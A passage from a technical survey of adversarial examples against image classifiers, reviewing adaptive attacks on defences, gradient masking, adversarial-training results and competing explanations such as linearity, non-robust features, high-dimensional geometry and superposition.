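Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that no fixed suite of attacks can be enough, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They circumvented thirteen published defences, choosing or designing an attack for each. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the tailored attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also doesn't apply directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious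 inputs.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept, so the loss curve is jagged and its slope at one point is a poor guide to how the loss changes nearby. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps, each time estimating a smoothed slope from the model's outputs at 20,000 nearby points. The attack used about two million evaluations per picture and reduced accuracy from 50% to 0.16%. An outsider with score access could do the same in principle, but few services would allow that many queries.

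Masked gradients combined with randomness can defeat the whole AutoAttack suite. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a finished classifier and trained it very briefly. This masked the gradient, but the Square Attack still partly succeeded. They then built three such models and picked one at random for each query, which stopped the Square Attack as well. On CIFAR-10, one of these ensembles kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for it. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but a researcher who runs AutoAttack privately may miss AutoAttack's warning about them. AutoAttack's recommended version for randomised models leaves out the Square Attack.

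### What adversarial training withstood

Adversarial training with a strong iterative attack has held up better. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Madry's group had claimed for its CIFAR-10 network. Uesato and colleagues didn't expect such training to mask gradients, but they checked whether a network had learned to do so in some subtler way. They measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and PGD failed but SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found the same pattern in a stronger network, with 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. In both cases PGD, the gradient attack, lowered accuracy slightly more, as it should if the gradient is informative.

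These networks still fail often. At 47% accuracy, a network misclassifies more than half the images under attack, including those it would get wrong anyway. The protection also does not extend far beyond the changes used in training, as the rotated images described earlier showed. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved.

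*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The models' robust accuracies on the leaderboard ranged from 25.32% for a small network to 59.56% for Swin-L, a large transformer that was the leader at the time. TREMBA and BASES each combine substitutes with queries, and LGV is a pure transfer attack. The attack figures are success rates.

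| Attack | ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| TREMBA | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| LGV | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Against an undefended ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded 90% of the time and BASES 81%. So adversarial training gives real protection against black-box attackers, at least for small changes to a given photograph. But an attacker who could switch photographs would need to try only about 12, on average, to get one past Swin-L with the Square Attack.

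### What a failed attack proves

Anyone can check a successful attack by submitting the input it produced to the model, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget and one set of substitute models, found nothing. Athalye and colleagues describe the same imbalance between an attacker, who has to find only one attack that works, and a defender, who has to show that none does.

An attack can fail on many images where another attack would succeed. On Swin-L, a tester who ran only the Square Attack would have missed about two thirds of the images on which AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack, succeeded. A tester who ran only LGV would have missed about 96% of them.

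How strong a defence appeared also depended on the attacker's substitute models. BASES succeeded on 1.3% of images against Swin-L when its substitutes had ordinary training, and on 12.6% when Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained substitutes instead. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the same change lowered the success rate from 81% to 18%. Substitutes seem to work best when their training resembles the target's. This may also explain why the leaderboard's second-ranked model, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, did worse against several black-box attacks than models ranked far below it.

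A failed attack is better evidence for a defence if the attack usually exposes weak ones. Suppose that half of all new defences are much weaker than claimed and that an attack exposes 40% of those. A success would prove that a defence is weak, but a failure would lower the probability of weakness only from 50% to 38%. If the attack exposed 90% of weak defences, a failure would lower it to 9%. The SPSA tests of adversarial training are more persuasive than most because SPSA had already broken other defences and came close to PGD's result, although Uesato and colleagues called their evidence "far from conclusive".

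### Is testing getting better?

Researchers now attack their own defences much more seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers in 2017 tried an attack designed for the defence, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked were still all weaker than claimed, and the designers of all but one acknowledged that the new attacks worked. Because the necessary techniques already existed, Tramèr and colleagues blame the way researchers used them. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

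The researchers picked the thirteen papers to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen defences isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. Some of the defences kept part of their robustness. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, still had 15% accuracy after the best attack the researchers could find.

Gradient masking still appears in newer work. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild a picture, and replaced one defence's gradient with random noise. The attack worked about as well with noise as with the real gradient, which suggests that the gradient contained almost no useful information and that the defence's apparent robustness came from masking. *Auto-ART* cites a re-evaluation of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, which found that certain training settings masked gradients and inflated its reported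 robustness. Another re-evaluation found that researchers had computed gradients incorrectly for defences that clean pictures with diffusion models, a type of image generator. The review describes the problem as "still evolving" and identifies no single procedure that can test fixed, random and multimodal models, as well as AI agents.

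## What did they show about why classifiers fail?

Any explanation of classifiers' mistakes has to account for the results of the outside attacks in earlier sections. A few random stripes or squares are often enough to cause an error. An example computed on one model also often fools another, and both models often give it the same wrong label.

### Pockets or straight lines?

Black-box attacks gave evidence against an early view that errors lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of inputs, like rational numbers among the reals. On this view, there is a pocket close to every photograph, but each is so small that an ordinary test almost never hits one, which would explain how an accurate classifier can fail right beside the inputs it gets right. A blind search would then almost never succeed, yet at least half of the Square Attack's successes against VGG-16 came from the stripes it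 starts with. Two separately trained networks should also have their pockets in different places, so attacks shouldn't transfer between them, but some attacks do transfer.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave more direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy perturbed an image of a handwritten digit in the direction of the gradient's signs, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks, which should have cancelled errors peculiar to any one network. The ensemble still mislabelled 87.9% of the examples computed against a single member.

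Their own explanation was that networks behave too much like linear classifiers. If a linear classifier has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

With 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, changing every input by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 10. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.1. A change too small to notice in any one pixel can therefore have a large total effect, while random noise of the same size has very little.

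A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong after a change of 0.25 per pixel, even though its single boundary is flat and has no pockets. The linear account also predicts transfer, because networks that resemble the linear classifier for their training data should have similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an example computed on the deep network, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when an RBF network, which is much less linear, replaced the linear classifier.

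Near-linear behaviour explains one-step attacks well but leaves other results unexplained. Ten small steps fool a substitute model far more often than one large step, so the loss must curve over that distance. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in their two-dimensional slice around the anemone fish picture. Moving the picture against the gradient, which at first makes VGG-16 more confident in the correct label, also reached the boundary much sooner than moving it in a random direction.

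The slice also contained a pocket, a small hole in VGG-16's correct region that no other model shared. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may partly explain why very small adversarial changes exist but transfer poorly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a further objection from Tanay and Griffin (2016), who argued that linearity was not a sufficient explanation and that boundaries tilt to pass close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

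### Patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers are vulnerable because photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears and tails, and an attacker can change the network's prediction by altering the patterns.

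To make this precise, let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ be any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average on the left is positive, and robustly useful if the average on the right is positive too:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Suppose a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If the allowed changes can move it by only 0.1, it stays at or above 0.9 for cats and at or below −0.9 for dogs, so it is robust. If they can move it by 3, an attacker can push it to −2 for cats and +2 for dogs, so it indicates the wrong animal under attack even though it is perfect on unaltered pictures. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up many of the same fragile features, which would explain why attacks transfer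 between them.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label for each CIFAR-10 photograph, altered the photograph slightly until a standard network gave it that label, and stored it under that label. A person would see, for example, an ordinary dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on only the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. One version of the training set used random labels, and the other gave every photograph in a class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog.

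| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed replacement labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that had learned what dogs look like would call them cats and score close to zero.

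In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way still resisted some attacks. When they rebuilt the pictures from a standard network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore make a network more or less vulnerable even when the training method stays the same.

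They also trained five network architectures on the pictures with fixed replacement labels. The more accurate an architecture became, the more often adversarial examples computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of that architecture. This is what we would expect if the networks share features, though five architectures is a small sample.

### Replies to the experiment

Three replies in the journal *Distill* tested whether the new networks had learned from invisible patterns. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that some visible information had leaked into the set with random labels. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features and trained on that set scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs. When trained on the set with fixed replacement labels, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so Goh considered the networks' results from that set more trustworthy.

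In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the photographs are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, and labeled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Wallace concluded that a trained network's wrong answers reveal much of what it has learned, and that the new network was in effect copying the old one.

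Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't transfer. He computed changes that fooled one network while pushing ten others towards the correct label. They fooled the first network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then used the altered pictures, with fixed replacement labels, to train a new network:

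| Attack used to alter the training pictures | Accuracy on the true labels | Agreement with the replacement labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to one network and contain nothing useful for another. The standard attack's results are also weaker evidence for invisible features than the original experiment, since the network mostly learned the visible pattern. The balance depends on how the experimenter measures and limits the change. With an L2 budget, the corresponding figures were 33.2% and 27.3%.

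Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that invisible features exist and that removing the quirks would not remove them, never that these features cause every error. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result counts against Wallace's explanation, because the labels in Nakkiran's set also matched a trained network's answers, yet a new network learned almost nothing from them about ordinary photographs.

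It is still unclear what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were useful, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two kinds of example and calls those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

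### Gradients at right angles

Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of their five ImageNet models and found cosines close to 0 for every pair. The gradients were therefore almost at right angles, whereas one might expect them to point the same way if the models used the same features. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against the linear account, in which adversarial changes line up with weights the models share.

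Because images have so many input numbers, an attack can transfer between two models even when the cosine between their gradients is close to 0. A color photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 input numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0026. If two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees, a small step along one model's gradient changes the other model's loss about 19 times as much as a random step of the same size usually would. But the attacker has to go 20 times as far as along the second model's own gradient for the same effect.

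The value of 0.05 is invented, but the calculation fits the earlier finding that only larger changes transfer well. Liu and colleagues also found that random noise transferred much worse than computed changes. Because the models' boundaries roughly coincide, an attacker can cross several of them by moving in a direction that is ideal for only one. Nearly perpendicular gradients rule out a simple version of the linear account in which all models have the same weights, but the models could still share a few features while each has many features of its own.

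### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Shared features help explain why a change that fools one model fools another, but not why such a small change is enough. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied distance in an artificial task. They drew random points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to identify which sphere each point came from.

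A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers used its gradient to search for errors, moving each point only along its own sphere so that the correct label couldn't change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, though it could have missed some.

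Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on the inner sphere have to be close if there are enough of them. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, the cap has to reach nearly to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, and so it comes close to almost every point.

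With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. The networks in the experiments came close to the limit, so they were nearly as robust as possible for their error rates.

In another geometric account, the errors lie away from the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe the data as a low-dimensional surface inside a space with many more dimensions. Training fixes the labels on the surface, but many directions lead off it to points where the classifier's labels are wrong. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on an artificial visual task. Keeping the attack on the surface removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest lay near the true boundary between classes,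 where people also find the task hard. Leaving the surface can't be the full explanation, because the errors on the spheres were on the data's surface.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar reasoning to photographs. Take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, a copy crosses it only if the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary exceeds the distance $d$. That part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, so

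$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The number of dimensions doesn't affect this. It does affect the total length of the noise, which is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ because every dimension contributes:

| Input numbers | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
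| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (224 pixels square) | 38.8 | 0.23 |

In three dimensions, the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy copy. For the large photograph, it is about 167 times closer than such a copy. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over that photograph, would alter each number by about 0.0006, or 0.15 of a step on the 0–255 scale. A classifier that fails on one in a hundred noisy copies of the photograph therefore has an error too close to the original for anyone to see the difference, even if its boundary is perfectly smooth.

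Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with real networks. For most test photographs, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. When they added noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ to an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to the boundary for that label. A targeted attack reached that label at a distance of 0.19. An attack that could end at any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so a calculation for one label can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

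In the slices they drew, errors from random noise and from gradient attacks belonged to the same connected region. This may help explain why the Boundary Attack works, because that attack starts from an obvious error and needs a continuous path back towards the seed.

A real boundary may be curved, but a theorem about Gaussian noise shows that, for a given error rate, a flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The theorem doesn't cover the original photograph. The wider pattern also has at least one exception. Madry's MNIST network resisted small changes without doing better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its boundary being far from flat.

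### Are such errors unavoidable?

Some theorems go further. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that one covers every imperfect classifier if the data are concentrated like points on a high-dimensional sphere. Another covers even perfect classifiers, assuming that the inputs fill a cube with every number between 0 and 1 and that no class is packed too densely into any part of it.

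Even a perfect classifier can be vulnerable. Suppose, for example, the inputs are spread evenly over the cube and the true label depends on whether their average brightness exceeds one half. The median distance from an input to the true boundary is about 0.2 in any number of dimensions. With 150,528 dimensions, two random inputs are about 158 apart. Nearly every input is therefore much closer to some input of the other class than to a random input, and a perfect classifier has to label the two classes differently.

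Photographs of cats and dogs don't fill a cube in this way. Random points in the cube look like static, and people can clearly tell the animals apart. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* also cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that geometry alone probably can't explain practical adversarial examples, because real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and human perception doesn't exactly follow a norm. The theorems explain how vulnerability can arise from the data alone, but nobody has shown that photographs meet their assumptions.

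### A robust classifier that training doesn't find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) argues that a robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to find. The two spheres illustrate a milder version of this problem. The network trained on 50 million points didn't learn to compare each point's distance from the centre with 1.15, a rule that would make no mistakes. To fool that rule, an attacker would have to move a point by 0.15 towards the other sphere, which would take it off its own sphere.

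Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that added up weighted squares of the inputs, a formula that suited the task. With unlimited data, it learned to separate the spheres perfectly, so it had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, well over half of its 500 weights were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy. It still made no mistakes on 20 million random points because the errors in its weights cancelled out, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't. Even when the researchers started a network at a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss but introduced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

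*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that handles the same task almost perfectly with a modest amount of data. The method connects nearby points, so that the inner sphere forms one large group. Standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly on this task in high dimensions.

Nakkiran gives another example, in which a network has to tell black images from white ones but 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had been trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, it failed after a change of 0.01.

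These examples show that common training methods can miss a robust solution, but not that every practical method must. For photographs, nobody has established that the main obstacle is computation rather than too little data.

### Recent tests

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as a cause, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Raising two of the features by 0.4 each lowers the reading of the third by 0.4, even though it wasn't changed directly. An attacker could combine many small changes like these so that their side effects add up.

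Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial networks changed their robustness, and that changing their robustness also changed superposition. In ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, they tested only the second effect and found that adversarial training affects superposition, so it is still unknown whether reducing superposition would make a full-sized network more robust.

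*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead attributes adversarial examples to the high number of dimensions in the set of inputs that a network classifies as one concept, such as "cat". Under this explanation, removing adversarial examples would require lowering that number. Unlike the off-surface account, it allows for errors on the surface where the data lie as well as off it.

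### What separates the accounts

All these accounts fit the fact that tiny changes can fool accurate classifiers. The success of adversarial training also does little to distinguish between them, because the training could work by removing fragile features, by moving a nearly flat boundary further away or by reducing superposition.

Transfer is more informative because geometry alone doesn't explain why two models should make the same mistake, while shared features do. A flat boundary 0.23 away determines how far an attacker has to move an input, but not in which direction. Shared features also best explain how a network can learn from altered pictures with wrong labels. But they don't predict the match between the distance to an error and the error rate on noisy inputs, which the geometric account does. Nakkiran's examples need another explanation because they depend on one network's quirks.

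The Square Attack is another test. Changing each of 150,528 numbers by 0.05 gives a total length of 19.4, more than 80 times the distance to the boundary in the worked case. If the attacker chose each sign independently at random, the chance of crossing that flat boundary would be only about two in a million, because nearly all of the change would run parallel to it. Vertical stripes with the same total length often succeed immediately. If real boundaries are about as far away as in the worked case, image classifiers must be far more sensitive to coarse patterns than to unstructured noise. That sensitivity comes from what the networks have learned about images rather than from high-dimensional geometry.

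Researchers could learn more by testing newly trained networks on inputs that score-based or label-only attacks found without using a substitute model. Inputs that also fool the new networks would suggest shared features or similar weights, while the rest would suggest quirks of the target.
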